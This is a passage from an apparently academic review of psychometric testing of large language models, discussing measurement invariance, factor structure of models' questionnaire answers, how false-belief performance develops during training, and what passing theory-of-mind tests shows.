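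Researchers can still report human scores for comparison without assuming invariance. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares nine models' personality scores with those of 603,322 people and calls the comparison purely descriptive.

### Whether models' answers have human-like factors

Researchers have to find the same factors in both groups before they can test for equal loadings. The main studies that looked for human-like factors in models' answers used personality or attitude questionnaires, so they provide only indirect evidence about tests of mindreading.

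In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, each of which answered them about 400 times. One questionnaire measures six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other measures dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. To get varied answers from the models, they changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

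The models' answers to the first questionnaire did not form the expected factors, while people's answers mostly did, though with a mediocre fit. GPT-4 Turbo answered some questions identically every time, which made factor analysis impossible. Fitting the expected factors gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. When the researchers let the data determine the factors, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions, on which agreeing lowers the score. The models seemed to respond more to the phrasing of the questions than to the traits. On the dark-trait questionnaire, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had too little in common to justify a factor analysis.

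This problem did not show in the total scores. Honesty-humility correlated negatively with the four dark traits both in people (between −0.33 and −0.57) and in GPT-4 (about −0.23), so a researcher who looked only at totals might have concluded that the questionnaires worked. Peereboom and colleagues could not run the usual test of invariance because the models' answers lacked the expected factors.

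Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design, which treated each model as a population and each run as a person. If a model is more like one person, the failure to find factors is much less surprising. If one child took the Strange Stories 400 times, her scores would vary with her attention and mood, and a factor analysis might find no theory-of-mind factor even if she understood every story. Peereboom and colleagues reply that the correlations between traits should still go in the expected direction, but GPT-3.5's were positive, at about 0.4. This reply isn't decisive, because correlations within one person can differ from those between people. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one typist makes more errors when hurrying.

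A comparison of many models avoids this objection. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-preference measures to 56 models. Between 81 and 90 per cent of the variation between models came from a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option, whatever the question, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people. Such a tendency could also affect scores on mindreading tests, for example on the *SimpleToM* question whose right answer is always "no".

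Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave a survey about Amazon's product recommendations to 248 people and 500 times each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. The survey measures how useful and easy to use people find the recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying. Most results met the usual standards. GPT-4o's loadings were between 0.86 and 0.94, similar to or higher than people's, and its alphas were above 0.90. Only LLaMA-2 fell clearly short, with an alpha of 0.41 for the questions about buying.

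The method probably explains much of these figures. The models' answers varied too little for statistical analysis, so the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model answer the rest in a way that followed from it. If the random answer was that recommendations are not at all enjoyable, a model that continues the text consistently will also rate them as not interesting. The high loadings then show that the model can identify which answers go together, which is a real skill but different from having an attitude to shopping. Lin warns that very high internal consistency can be a sign of this.

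The factors were also related differently in the models than in people. Ease of use predicted people's buying intentions much better than usefulness did (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22). In all four models, usefulness was the better predictor; in GPT-4o the coefficients were 0.30 for ease of use and 0.46 for usefulness. Li, Lin and colleagues count this as agreement because all the coefficients are positive and statistically significant. That is a low standard, since a retailer who relied on the models would improve usefulness when ease of use matters more to buyers.

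Newer models can reproduce human factors better when they imitate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave models information about individual people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. Gemma-4-31B's answers had configural invariance with human answers in several conditions. Other models often reached it only after the researchers removed some questions, and Qwen 3.5 Plus failed in one condition. Models' answers can therefore sometimes have a human-like structure, but configural invariance is too weak to justify comparing averages, and the differences between the "twins" come from the people they imitate.

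Cronbach's alpha alone can't show whether a test measures the same thing in models as in children. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports that three models' answers to a standard personality test fitted the human factors very badly, even where alpha was high. A study of theory of mind would need to give the same varied items to many children and many unrelated models, then compare each item's loading and threshold between the two groups.

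### How false-belief performance develops during training

Researchers can also check whether a model acquires an ability in a sensible order, as they do with children. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested versions of two open model families, Olmo2 and Pythia, saved at different points in training. They used 192 short stories based on 12 templates. In one, David leaves wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David sees the move in some versions but not in others. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two places.

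Only large models trained on a lot of text did well, and only late in training. The Pythia models, which had much less training, stayed at chance whatever their size. By the end of the main stage of training, the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters beat chance on false-belief stories when the sentence contained "thinks", but did worse than chance when it didn't. Later training to follow instructions and match people's preferences helped the larger model with sentences that lacked the word.

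The word "thinks" also made models more likely to choose the old location when David had seen the move. In everyday writing, people often use "thinks" when someone is wrong, so the models may have learned to expect a mistake after it. This is another difference in intercepts, because the word changes the score without any change in what the character knows.

Rivière and colleagues then asked about the facts of the story, much as experimenters ask children control questions. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to say where the wine was at the start and at the end before it did well on false beliefs, the order one would expect if it were reasoning about the scene. But it had trouble saying who had put the wine in its first location. It also tended to say that Marta would think the wine was in the garage, although she had moved it herself. Control questions helped to rule out forgetfulness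 as an explanation for children's failures in the Sally-Anne study, but here the model's answers to them cast doubt on its successes, because a test taker that has lost track of who moved the wine can hardly work out what each character believes.

The models in the two families are much smaller than today's leading models, and the stories all follow the same pattern, so newer systems may not make the same errors. The method should apply to any newer system whose developers publish versions from different stages of training.

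### What a pass shows

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dilemma that Kosinski raised. Either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists should reconsider the tests. But a test can be valid for children and invalid for models if it lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it doesn't measure the same thing in both groups.

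Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. A model has theory of mind in the behavioural sense if it infers the same mental states from someone's actions as people do. To have it in the computational sense, it must also infer them by the same kind of process. Some researchers also require that process to use a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Favourable and critical studies can both be right, because favourable ones mostly show that models reach the same conclusions as people, while critical ones mostly use altered stories to show that the process differs.

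The behavioural view suits anyone who has to decide whether to use a model. A teacher who wants help explaining a story to a confused pupil needs the model to work out what the pupil has misunderstood, and has little reason to care how it does so. Judging a model by its behaviour still takes more than good scores on published stories, which are weak evidence of how it will deal with real pupils. The tests have to cover the situations in which people will use the model, including ones where it must act on what it infers.

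Hu and colleagues prefer the computational view because no test can cover every situation that calls for mindreading. If researchers know how a model reaches its answers, they can better predict when it will fail. But nobody has settled how people read minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* sets out three rival accounts, in which people apply a theory of minds, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or do both. Researchers therefore can't yet say exactly which process a model would have to match.

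Researchers can still look inside models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study of two models with about 7 billion parameters each, in which researchers could use the models' internal activity to tell what a character believed and, separately, what was true. Changing that activity changed the models' answers, even on kinds of task the researchers had not used to find it. A simple habit of naming the original location would not explain this, so these models did represent beliefs and use them. But another study found that models' representations of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt.

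Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI systems and to develop new tests for them. They compare giving a model a human test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Their criticism of age equivalents and human norms is sound. Replacing the tests is harder, because a new test also needs a defined population of models, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that models may change too fast for anyone to define that population. A test designed for models can also fail to predict what they do, according to the title of *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*. A test of whether a model understands people will also always need people to establish the right answers.

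Sühr and colleagues accept that existing tests can be useful for ranking models, at least when the models have had the same training data. Lin would also let researchers keep using adapted human tests, provided their claims match their evidence. Lin would normally give a score a name that describes the behaviour, such as "accuracy on false-belief questions", and use the human term, here "theory of mind", only when researchers have shown that the test measures the same thing in models as in people.
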